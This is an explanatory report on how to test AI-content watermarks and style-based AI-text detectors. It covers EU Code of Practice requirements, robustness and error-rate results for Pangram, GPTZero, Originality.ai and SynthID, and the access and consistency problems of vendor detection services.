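Measure 3.2 of the EU Code of Practice, on reliability, lists useful conditions for a test. Signatories measure how accurately they detect unaltered content, and how this accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. Their samples must include their own marked output and other content.

Measure 3.3, on robustness, covers what happens after somebody alters the content. The table sorts the ordinary alterations it lists by medium.

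| Alteration | Images and video | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in place | Compression, noise, filtering, screenshots, new file format | Compression, noise, voice enhancement | Replaced words, look-alike characters |
| Changes of position or timing | Cropping, mirroring, rotation, resizing | Pitch shifting, time stretching | Added or deleted characters, paraphrase, translation into another language and back |
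| Leaving digital form | Printing and scanning, filming a screen | Playback and re-recording | Printing, scanning and text recognition |

Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content. An expert study for the European Commission (2026) counts resistance to forgery as part of reliability, so a tester who uses either term should define it.

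Neither measure sets a maximum error rate or says how strong the alterations should be. "Survives compression" could refer to a barely noticeable loss of quality or a severe one, so the tester has to fix the settings in advance. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) offers some reasonable ones for images. The researchers applied three alterations separately to 500 watermarked images:

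- JPEG compression at quality 80, which is typical of the web;
- a 10% crop around the centre, followed by enlargement to the original size;
- a simulated screenshot, reduced to 75% of the original resolution, compressed at quality 70 and enlarged again.

The tester should alter the negatives in the same way, because editing can also cause false positives. In Tamim and Khan's test, the SynthID-Text detector wrongly flagged ten of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%).

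Signatories to the European Commission's Code may meet these requirements with all their marks combined. An image that has lost its watermark but kept its signed metadata would count as detected, although most platforms remove the metadata. The Code also commits signatories to indicate which kind of mark a result is based on, where technically feasible, so an outsider can report a separate rate for each kind.

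### Independent robustness results

Independent tests suggest that some image watermarks survive compression well. Dao and colleagues compressed images to JPEG quality 50, which is lower than usual on the web. They detected practically all images marked with Tree-Ring, Stable Signature or VideoSeal, a watermark from Meta researchers, across the compressed images and the uncompressed originals. These are research methods, so the result does not transfer to the version of SynthID that OpenAI uses. Ali's test shows only that this version survived posting on X in at least 36 cases. Stronger alterations are more of a problem. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark for invisible image watermarks, notes that earlier studies found that some marks do not survive when another AI model regenerates the picture.

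Paraphrasing makes text watermarks much harder to detect. WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark summarised by Tamim and Khan, tested ten text watermarks on three open models. The detection rate for SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% on unaltered text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. When a stronger model did the paraphrasing, the detection rate for every watermark fell below 30%. Detection rates also depended heavily on the model that wrote the text. After the same alteration, the rate for the green–red scheme was 85.8% on one model and 33.4% on another. A vendor's robustness figure for one model is therefore weak evidence of how well the watermark will survive on its next model.

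Tamim and Khan's results after paraphrasing were worse than WaterPark's, but the six detected texts are too few for a precise rate. Their detector also missed most unaltered texts, possibly in part because they used a fixed threshold that they had not set to reach a particular false-positive rate.

WaterPark covers only text and *WARP* only images, so neither helps with audio. OpenAI says that clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally give the best results and that short or heavily modified clips may go undetected, but it gives no rates. An outsider could test clips of 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds in their original form, after compression, and after playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them on a phone. They would need separate results for speech and music, and for quiet and noisy rooms.

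### NIST guidance and public benchmarks

No existing third-party protocol covers the whole test. In 2024, the US standards institute NIST published an overview of techniques for identifying synthetic content, including watermarks and ways to evaluate them. Nemecek and colleagues consider it too general to use as a test procedure. An older NIST guide to digital forensics divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. It would help a tester document where each item came from, but Tamim and Khan know of no watermark evaluation that follows it in full.

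Public benchmarks are more specific about alterations. According to *WARP*, the earlier image benchmark WAVES used 20 attacks but covered only three watermarks, while W-Bench tested 11 watermarks against 13 attacks. *WARP* provides a common software library and a larger comparison. Researchers run such benchmarks on methods they can operate themselves, so the results don't account for the threshold, key or product coverage of a vendor's live service.

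The benchmarks are also hard to compare. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the benchmarks use different metrics, text lengths, attacks and false-positive rates, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another. In their own experiment, they set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of unmarked text from the same AI models, but they did not measure how often it would flag human writing.

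Tamim and Khan combine several criteria into a Forensic Readiness Score, which awards up to 60 points and adds three requirements that a method must pass regardless of its points. The Unigram watermark, which uses the same green list at every position, scored 40 and was rated "conditionally" ready, even though its detector missed 25 of 30 unaltered texts and paraphrasing removed the mark from every text it did detect. Tamim and Khan present this as a limit of point scores. A buyer should therefore ask for the separate error rates behind any overall grade.

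### OpenAI's research partners

OpenAI says on its help page that a small group of outside researchers is helping it understand what its text watermark can and can't do, and improve it. The page names John Thickstun of Cornell University, Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT). It includes no findings from them, and does not say whether they can query the live detector without limits or whether they need OpenAI's consent to publish unfavourable results.

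Two of the partners have published relevant work. Thickstun co-wrote a 2023 paper on watermarks that leave the model's word probabilities unchanged. Vechev worked on the presence tests described earlier. In 2026, he and two colleagues released AutoMark, a system in which AI agents propose new text watermarks and a program checks them automatically. Dao and colleagues credit AutoMark with the stricter threshold described above, and with the observation that controlling the average false-positive rate across keys does not control the rate for a single key. AutoMark was designed to find better watermarks, so it doesn't supply the missing error rates for OpenAI's live detector.

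## Testing detectors that look for signs of AI rather than a mark

A style-based detector can judge text from any AI system, including systems that add no watermark. Some institutions already act on the results. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that the AI conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks in 2026 with a commercial detector from the company Pangram and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the submissions, without review. GPTZero, Originality.ai and Turnitin sell rival products.

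### How vendors train a detector

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) and Pangram's own account describe roughly this procedure:

1. The vendor collects human texts and has language models write a close counterpart to each.
2. It trains a neural network to tell the two groups apart. The network gives each text a score.
3. It runs the network over large collections of human text, adds the texts that the network wrongly flags to the training data, and trains again. Pangram says that several rounds of this bring its false-positive rate close to zero.
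4. It sets thresholds that turn scores into labels. Pangram 3.3, for example, labelled a text human up to a score of 0.25 and AI from 0.75, with two degrees of AI assistance in between.

According to *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), Pangram 4's score is the estimated probability of AI generation plus half the estimated probability of AI assistance, so it is not the probability that a machine wrote the text. Pangram also states that its "high", "medium" and "low" confidence labels are not calibrated probabilities.

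Outsiders don't always know how a commercial detector works. The paper on peer reviews describes GPTZero as a trained neural classifier, while the research group Epoch AI says it relies on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies. A tester can measure the detector's error rates without knowing which description is right.

### Why the error rate has to be measured

A watermark's key is random, so the vendor can calculate how often text written without the key would match it by chance. A style-based detector has no random key, and its score for a human text depends on how closely it resembles the AI text the detector was trained on. No formula describes how all people write. Dao and colleagues point out that detectors like Pangram and GPTZero therefore have no guaranteed false-positive rate, however well they perform in tests.

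A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small detector that Pangram has released openly. They set its threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when AI text was still rare. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The false flags clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them.

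Even the ranking of two detectors can change with the type of website. On English pages from .edu sites, the open Pangram model wrongly flagged 2.2% as AI-written, while Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on labelled examples, wrongly flagged 4.9%. On .com sites, the open Pangram model wrongly flagged 5.2% and Binoculars 3.0%.

### Why outsiders can test it more easily

Anyone can buy access to most of these detectors, and the tester doesn't need a key or text from a particular vendor's system. The tester can take human texts from archives that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and generate AI texts with any available model. The tester can also run the test without the detector vendor's knowledge.

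The main obstacle to testing is the price. Pangram 4's programming interface costs $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). To confirm the false-positive rate of 0.0041% that Pangram claims, a tester would have to run about 73,000 human-written texts with no false flags. At 500 words each, they would cost about $18,000. Kharisma reports that a group at TU Darmstadt left commercial detectors out of a benchmark because testing them would have cost over $1,500.

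### What goes wrong in vendors' own tests

Vendors often advertise accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collected claims of 99.98% for Pangram 3.0 and of 99.39% and 99.76% for GPTZero, all from the vendors' own marketing or benchmarks. Accuracy counts both missed AI texts and wrongly flagged human ones, so it depends on the share of human texts in the test. If a detector catches all of 900 AI texts and wrongly flags 10 of 100 human ones, its accuracy is 99% but its false-positive rate is 10%. GPTZero does give a false-positive rate, 0.08%, with its 99.76% figure.

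A test can also be too similar to the training data. When Visokay and colleagues excluded test texts that came from the collection Pangram used for training, the open model's detection rate for fully AI-generated English text fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of that version, distinguishes between tests on familiar and unfamiliar sources, but its main tables don't label the rows as one or the other.

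The choice of human texts matters as much. Pangram 3.3's false-positive rate ranged from 0.00% on speeches to 0.49% on poetry, so a vendor can lower its average rate by testing fewer poems. Pangram warns that bullet-point lists, technical manuals, reference sections and mathematical text are more prone to false positives. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation treats AI translations and reference sections as out of scope. A journal that submits whole papers, including their references, is therefore checking some text that the vendor's claim does not cover.

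Another weakness is choosing the threshold after seeing the results. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an independent study from the University of Chicago, shows how much this can change a detector's measured error rate. Jabarian and Imas first gave every detector the threshold that worked best on each genre in their own test set. Originality.ai then missed at most 4.4% of the text by Claude Opus 4 in any genre. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 for all genres, it missed 37%. Its best threshold for novels had been 0.0032, which a customer would have had no reason to choose.

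The false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from real university applications from before ChatGPT. GPTZero rarely labelled them "AI", but its false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results were also counted. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" included. An admissions officer who treats "mixed" as suspicious therefore needs the higher figure.

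### Independent tests of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai

The table gives the main results from four independent tests. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and matching texts from four AI models. The table shows their results at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Epoch AI used the detectors' default verdicts on passages of about 500 words by 99 authors. Nakajima and Mizuno tested scientific abstracts, and Visokay and colleagues tested random web pages.

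| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7%, depending on the AI model |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 versions | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0% with a plain prompt, 10% when imitating an author |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% plain, 11% imitating |
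| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 0.3% plain, 18% imitating |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, September 2026 | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the AI model |
| Visokay and colleagues, October 2026 | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English benchmark texts |

Good evidence supports Pangram's low false-positive rate on ordinary prose. GPTZero also did well, but Originality.ai did worse on fiction, wrongly flagging 16 of Epoch AI's 165 fiction passages and only three of the other 330.

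The share of missed texts varies far more. The detectors Epoch AI tested caught nearly everything that models wrote from a short prompt. When the models were given five passages by an author and imitated the style, each of the three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific passages, though that figure comes from only 33 texts.

Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions condense published abstracts into key points and then write new abstracts from those points. They counted an abstract as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, which is the most generous rule for the detector. Pangram still missed from 26.5% of the abstracts in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 missed 0.00% of 48,443 AI-written academic texts. Rewritten human abstracts are probably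 harder to recognise than papers that a model wrote from scratch, but a journal editor is likely to receive both.

Jabarian and Imas propose that buyers set a maximum false-positive rate, then compare how much AI text each detector misses at that level. This is fairer than applying the same score threshold of 0.5 to every detector, because vendors' scores have different scales. With a maximum false-positive rate of 0.5%, they found that only Pangram still detected AI text well. They also tried a maximum of 0.01%, but their sample of 1,992 human passages was too small to measure a rate that low. A single false positive would be a rate of 0.05%, so a detector could meet the limit only by flagging none of the passages.

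Turnitin appears less often in independent tests. Kharisma, who works for a company that checks its own blog posts with Pangram, summarises a Vrije Universiteit Brussel study of 160 academic papers. Turnitin flagged none of the human papers, but it also missed all the fully AI-written ones.

Comparing two detectors with each other can't replace testing them on texts of known origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which Pangram's two founders co-wrote, compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI. Either detector could be wrong about any of these 118 articles.

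### Pangram's report on version 4

Pangram released version 4 of its detector in July 2026. In the company's own tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.0041% of a million English web texts, or one in about 24,000, and missed 0.34% of some 520,000 AI texts from 26 models. Visokay and colleagues' two false flags in 20,100 pages are compatible with the claimed false-positive rate, which would produce about one, but also with a rate several times higher. Even so, this result is stronger than the one in Pangram's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2024 self-test that found a false-positive rate of 0.19% on almost 2,000 documents.

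The claims about missed text are less well supported. Pangram reports that version 4 misses 1.24% of AI text across 18 languages, and that the worst rate is 5.3%, in Urdu. Visokay and colleagues found that it missed 29% of the AI texts in a multilingual benchmark. Those texts came from models of around 2023, and Pangram may have concentrated on newer ones. The 29% figure may therefore be too high for a newspaper checking a current article, but it is relevant to a researcher studying web pages from 2023.

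Pangram also reports that version 4 scored lower than version 3 on every part of DetectRL, a public benchmark, as Kharisma notes. A buyer who upgrades can't assume the new version is better on every kind of text.

### RAID and the 2023 finding on non-native writers

RAID, a large public benchmark from 2024, made it easier to compare detectors on the same texts. It covers many subjects and AI models, but most of the models date from around 2023. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) therefore used only RAID's human texts and generated new AI texts with recent models. Pangram and GPTZero classified all 200 human texts and all the new AI texts correctly.

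Scores on RAID also depend on who runs the test. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 missed 0.93% of the AI texts in a random sample from RAID. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13%. It missed 4% of the AI texts that the open Pangram model caught, which were 72% of the total, and 36% of the rest. The two tests may have used different parts of RAID. Pangram does not appear on RAID's public leaderboard, according to Kharisma, so there is no neutral figure to check these results against.

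In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged English essays by non-native speakers more often than those by native speakers. Masrour and colleagues ran Pangram 3.3 on the 91 non-native essays from that study, and it flagged none. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the essays have been public for years and, as Pangram itself warns, vendors can easily train on published benchmarks. Even if Pangram didn't train on them, 91 essays are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3%. In the Brussels study, neither Pangram nor Turnitin flagged any of the 40 papers by non-native writers.

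Pangram 3.3 also wrongly flagged 0.17% of academic texts that had gone through Google Translate, compared with 0.02% of academic writing in English. The higher figure is one text out of 600, so it may be due to chance. Pangram said at the time that version 3.3 produced fewer false positives on non-native English than version 3.2. The best current detectors no longer seem to have the large bias found in 2023, but a university with many international students would need several thousand of those students' older essays to confirm a rate as low as 0.1%.

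### Why results expire

A good detector can fail when a new AI model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on AI-rewritten abstracts and set the thresholds to flag 1% of human-written ones. Detectors whose training data included a given model version caught a median of 99.9% of that version's abstracts. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually caught more than 85%, but they caught only 26.6% of abstracts from GPT-5 and 3.8% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

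Training a detector on new models can also make it worse at recognising old ones. The detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-4. Covering all 23 model versions at once did not fully solve the problem. When the researchers ran all 23 detectors and counted a flag from any of them, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer abstracts.

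The failures coincided with large changes in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often two model versions use each word, with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)

where D measures how far one set of frequencies departs from another. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions have no words in common. The larger the divergence between two versions, the worse a detector trained on one recognised the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). An outsider needs only sample texts to calculate it, so it could show which new models call for a retest.

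Commercial detectors show the same pattern. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts as fully human shortly after OpenAI released the model in March 2026. Version 3.3.2 did much better. Pangram acknowledged in May that its detector had been mistaking some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models for human writing. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram 3.3.2 most often missed text from Muse-Glimmer, a model released about three months after that version of the detector.

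The detector can change too. Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026, replaced it with 3.3.1 two days later, and released 3.3.2 on 18 May. It said the last update might change up to 3% of predictions, which is about 300 times the claimed false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Pangram retired 3.3.2 on 30 September, so nobody can repeat the tests by Epoch AI or by Nakajima and Mizuno on the same detector.

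A tester can limit these problems in several ways:

- Request a specific version by name and record it with the date. Kharisma warns that programs that did not name a version would switch from Pangram 3 to Pangram 4 automatically.
- Save the scores as well as the labels, so that a change of threshold is visible later.
- Keep an unpublished set of human and AI texts and run it again after every update. Comparing the results text by text reveals changes that an overall rate can hide.
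- Add texts from each important new model, and keep those from old models in the set.

Each repeat should also include some new texts, in case the vendor has trained on the old ones. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. Until such audits exist, a buyer should treat any error rate as valid only for the detector version and AI models tested.

### The EU Code's view

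The European Commission's Code of Practice calls this approach forensic detection and treats it as an optional way to recognise content that has lost its marks. When the Code appeared in June 2026, it said such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Signatories that use them may restrict the results to verified experts.

This judgement looks too harsh for ordinary English prose. Pangram 3.3.2, a style-based detector, caught all 297 AI passages in Epoch AI's test that came from plain prompts and flagged none of the 495 human-written ones. The Code accepts text watermarks, yet OpenAI's own detection rates for the textGrain watermark are lower, even on psychology. Epoch AI's passages were longer, which makes detection easier, but the style-based detector is clearly not the weaker method here.

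However, the Code's requirements extend beyond ordinary English prose to every provider's output in all EU languages, including text that somebody has altered. The high miss rates for non-English text, imitated styles and rewritten abstracts support the caution in the Code. Pangram's labels also don't identify which company's system wrote a text, whereas the Code calls for signatories to detect content from their own systems.

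A provider could avoid some of these failures by building a detector for its own models. It can train the detector on their output before releasing them. Nakajima and Mizuno's 99.9% result suggests that this could work well, but they trained and tested on abstracts from a single journal. The provider would still have to show that its detector works on other kinds of text and in other languages.

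## Relying on a detection service run by vendors

Someone who wants to check one image or passage will upload it to the vendor's detection service and read the answer, rather than run a study with thousands of items. Far more people can now do this for images, video and audio, but access for text is still limited.

### Who can check what

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. Previously, only selected journalists, media professionals and researchers could use it. Kohli (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026) presents it as a way to recognise media made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Simons (*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026) asked Google about logging in and learned that users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

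| Service | What it checks | Whose marks it finds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao; Apple "soon" | Anyone with one of the three accounts |
| Google's Gemini chatbot | Images, video, audio | Google | Gemini users |
| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI | Anyone |
| OpenAI's API | Images, and audio of up to 60 seconds | OpenAI | API customers, within strict limits |
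| OpenAI's text detector | Text | OpenAI | Organisations that OpenAI approves |
| Claude Content Checker | Content Credentials in files | Anthropic | Free to use |
| Anthropic's text detector | Text | Anthropic | Eligible organisations and some business customers, in a private preview |

Google's site does not accept text, and it can be hard to find out whether a given Google service marks its text. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game says they must mark AI-written scenes under the AI Act unless Google already does so. They found no definitive statement from Google on whether Gemini API text is marked.

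For images, the SynthID Detector returns either "detected" or "not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, the site's FAQ states that false alarms occur very rarely and advises users to collect other evidence too. Rijo found no error rates in the site's documents. The nearest figure comes from a 2025 paper by Google researchers, who detected 99.72% of marked images after severe alterations, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That test used a version of the watermark for partner companies, so it doesn't measure the website's accuracy.

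Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, points out that a positive result doesn't show whether AI made a file or somebody only edited it with AI. Negative results are easier to misread. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, uploaded an image made with Grok, whose maker is not a SynthID partner. Google's site found no watermark and added that it was "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner". This was correct, but the site doesn't give its detection rate, which users would need to judge how reliable such an answer is. Novak also expects some people to take a missing watermark as a sign that a picture is real.

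### Contradictory answers about the same file

In January 2026, the White House posted a doctored photograph that showed an activist crying during her arrest. Reporters uploaded it to Gemini and asked for a SynthID check. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the image, and the reporters published that finding. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) says that Google could not reproduce the result and asked for the files. When the reporters tried again, Gemini called the picture authentic without mentioning SynthID. On a third attempt, it reported that a SynthID check had found no sign of Google's AI.

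The Intercept sent Google the files but had not kept the exact wording of its first prompt, and Google never explained the discrepancy. Outsiders had no other easy way to look for the watermark, so they could not tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the third was a false negative.

The fact-checking site Lead Stories made more progress on a similar problem in July because it used files of known origin. For *Warning*, Schenk (2026) made an image and a video with Gemini and took a photograph and a video with a phone. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one real file and one AI file, varying the order, and asked about each. Every time, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second, so it cleared AI files and flagged real ones. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other material. On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk's own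 tests supported this. The fault probably lay in how the chatbot relayed results, not in the watermark, but a user who saw only the answer could not have known this.

Disputes continued after the detector moved to its own website. On 21 October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them denied it, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. The update suggests that Google found a fault, though a poster may not know, or may not say, how a picture was edited. Anyone who checks those images today will use a different version of the tool and may get a different answer.

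A vendor's detector can also fail to detect the vendor's own marks. Constantin and Novak both mention a July Reuters investigation that found Meta's checker failed to recognise some images from Meta's own AI after cropping.

### The EU Code's rules on access

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must provide a way to detect every kind of mark they use. The European Commission's text lets them offer a public specification, a program to download or an online service. With a specification or a program, outsiders run the check on their own computers, so the vendor cannot give different people different answers. But for an ordinary keyed watermark, the vendor would have to hand out the key or a program that contains it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer their watermark checks as online services.

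The Code sets these conditions for access:

- Detection is free. A vendor with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs may charge a reasonable fee to people who submit very large numbers of requests.
- Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers (bodies that report illegal content to platforms), independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations always get free access, with no limit on the number of requests.
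- If the general public may see the content, the general public must be able to check it. Vendors may restrict watermark checks on free-form text, such as text copied from a chat, to verified experts with a legitimate need. The reason is that unreliable results could mislead people, and the restriction must end once detection is good enough.
- The signed result that users can request must identify the detection service, as well as giving the hash and time mentioned earlier.
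- A vendor that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older content. If it stops offering a detector it developed and has no replacement, it must give the old one to the authorities.

The services available so far don't obviously meet all of these conditions. Rijo reports that Google's website has daily limits and that its terms ban bulk checks by software. OpenAI strictly limits use of its API and considers requests for higher limits case by case. Under the Code, a university is entitled to check 10,000 images, but neither company's limits guarantee that it can. Google and OpenAI could comply by giving such users separate access, so an outsider who reaches the limit should ask for it and keep the reply.

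The sample response in OpenAI's API documentation includes the time of the check but neither a hash of the file nor a signature. OpenAI may provide signed results on request, as the Code requires, but the documentation does not describe them.

Anthropic's list of eligible organisations closely follows the Code's, and applicants can register through a form. OpenAI's examples of organisations it approves for text checks don't include newspapers or fact-checkers, but both are on the Code's list and could cite it in an application.

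For AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, the AI Act's duty to mark output and make it detectable only applied from 2 December, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Some gaps were therefore still lawful in the autumn.

### Four routes to interoperability

Somebody with an image of unknown origin may still have to try several services. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of four ways:

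1. They can adopt a standard access method. A program could then send a file to all the relevant vendors' detectors and read the answers in a common format.
2. They can put a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use.
3. They can run a shared detector through a consortium that any other signatory can join.
4. They can choose another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

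The standard access method would probably help testers most. An outsider could write their own program, send the same file to every vendor and save each answer separately. They would soon notice if a vendor's detector flagged another company's images. But each vendor would still calculate its own answer, and nobody else could check the calculation.

An outsider can use a signpost to learn which detector a file points to without any vendor's help. This is weak evidence of the file's origin, because a signal that anyone can read is generally easier to copy or erase than a secret one. A forged signpost should lead to a detector that finds no watermark. If someone has erased the signpost, the outsider has to try every service. Freshfields notes that the Code's second draft would have made a publicly readable watermark mandatory for images, audio and video. The final version made it one option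 among several.

With a shared detector, one upload covers every member of the consortium. That is convenient for a newsroom, but a tester may see only a combined answer and not know whose detector produced it. The Code requires the shared detector to treat members alike and to work with other detection services, but it does not require the operator to be independent of the vendors. An outsider can't judge what the fourth route would reveal until a vendor describes its solution.

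Google's website already resembles a shared detector, though Google runs it. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* gives an example of what such a service can show. In the summer of 2026, a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms while people were speculating about his health. The image had been screenshotted, but the watermark survived, so a check could identify it as AI-made without any signed metadata it might once have carried.

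A check like this is convincing partly because Google had no obvious reason to falsely report a watermark. But if a vendor's own system may have produced a defamatory image or an election fake, the vendor might prefer the answer "not detected". A shared website does nothing to rule out a false answer.

### How outsiders could expose inconsistent answers

If Google's detection service had digitally signed its first answer, The Intercept's reporters could have proved that the service returned it for exactly that file. Google could not then have treated the failure to reproduce the answer as a reason for doubt. Two signed answers with the same file hash and opposite verdicts are evidence that the service is inconsistent, and the operator cannot deny having issued them.

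Two conflicting verdicts on the same file don't show which one is wrong. The Code's minimum contents also omit the detector's version and threshold, so the operator can attribute the difference to an update. A tester should therefore ask for a version number on every result. If a reporter checks an original and an editor checks a copy from WhatsApp, the hashes won't match, so different verdicts prove nothing about the operator's honesty.

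Signed results only help if the people who hold them compare them. An operator could make that easier by publishing a log of every answer, in a form that would show if anyone later removed or altered an entry. Anyone could then search the log for files that had received two different verdicts. But a log of file hashes would reveal that somebody had checked a particular file, which could endanger a journalist with a leaked photograph. The operator could protect the journalist by disguising each hash with a random value known only to the user, but then others could no longer search for the file. The Code doesn't require a public log, and its privacy rules would limit what one could contain.

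Outsiders can submit the same file repeatedly without waiting for the operator to introduce signatures or logs. If an operator returned a false answer to 5% of requests at random, 59 repeats would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Repeat tests should come from different accounts, places and networks, because an operator could treat known testers better than everyone else. This is harder with text detectors because OpenAI and Anthropic approve each organisation that uses their detectors. They therefore know who is asking, and a small research group can't easily pose as an ordinary user. Colleagues at several approved institutions could still submit the same passages independently and compare the results.

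Checking a file repeatedly won't expose an operator that gives everyone the same false answer about it. Somebody else has to run the detector. OpenAI's images already allow a partial test, because both OpenAI's page and Google's website look for their SynthID watermark. If one finds it in an image and the other does not, one of them has probably made a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent services, because Google developed the watermark and outsiders don't know how much software the two services share. A fault in any shared part would affect both.

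A stronger arrangement would give the detector and key to several organisations with no stake in the outcome, such as a university and a regulator. The vendor could then no longer hide an embarrassing result by changing its own service's answer. But each extra operator is another place the key could leak from. The operators would also depend on the vendor for the right key and an up-to-date detector. If the vendor left out one product's key, all of them would report "not detected" for that product's output.

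These measures all compare answers with one another, so they cannot rule out a false answer about a disputed file if everyone receives the same one. Ruling that out would require a proof that the operator ran the agreed detector on that file.

### Do open detectors help attackers?

The main argument against unlimited checks is that they help people who want to remove or forge a watermark. An attacker can change a file slightly, check it, and repeat until the verdict changes. Luan and colleagues' forgery result, mentioned earlier, is an example for text. Because of this risk, the Code encourages rate limits and calls for vendors to protect access where uncontrolled use could compromise the watermark, although it also provides for unlimited checks by researchers and journalists.

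The strength of this argument depends on the type of content. Rewriting removes most text watermarks without querying the detector, so closing a text detector does little to prevent removal. It protects more against forgery, because a forger needs to know whether the result passes. Image watermarks are harder to remove by ordinary editing, so an attacker gains more from testing each attempt. Yet vendors have opened their image detectors to the public and closed their text detectors. The Code's stated reason for restricting text detectors is the risk of misleading results, not security.

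Vendors have three main defences, and each makes honest testing harder.

Rate limits slow both attackers and testers. An attacker can spread requests over many accounts, but a university that identifies itself under the terms of service can't. A limit on near-identical uploads would hurt the attacker more, because an attacker tends to submit many variants of one file, whereas someone measuring a false-positive rate tends to submit thousands of unrelated files once each. To apply such a limit, the operator has to keep some record of recent files. According to Rijo, Google's website keeps a fingerprint of every upload for 24 hours, which might be enough. The limit would still hinder robustness tests, in which researchers compress or crop the same picture in many ways.

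If a detector returned a score, an attacker could see whether each change brought a file closer to the threshold. Google's website and OpenAI's API hide this by returning only "detected" or "not detected". But testers then cannot check whether the scores behave as the vendor's statistics predict, or distinguish a file that narrowly missed the threshold from one with no trace of a watermark. An operator could reduce this conflict between security and testing by accepting a batch of 1,000 files and returning only the number it flagged. The tester would get an error rate, while an attacker would learn little about any one file. However, the tester could not tell which kinds of file cause errors unless each batch contained only one kind.

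Restricting access to verified users makes abuse easier to trace, but it also lets vendors choose who examines them. The Code limits this by naming the groups that must have access, but someone still has to decide who counts as an independent researcher. Even Desyatirikov's audit of Claude had to proceed without Anthropic's detector. A freelance journalist or a blogger with the right skills may also struggle to get access.

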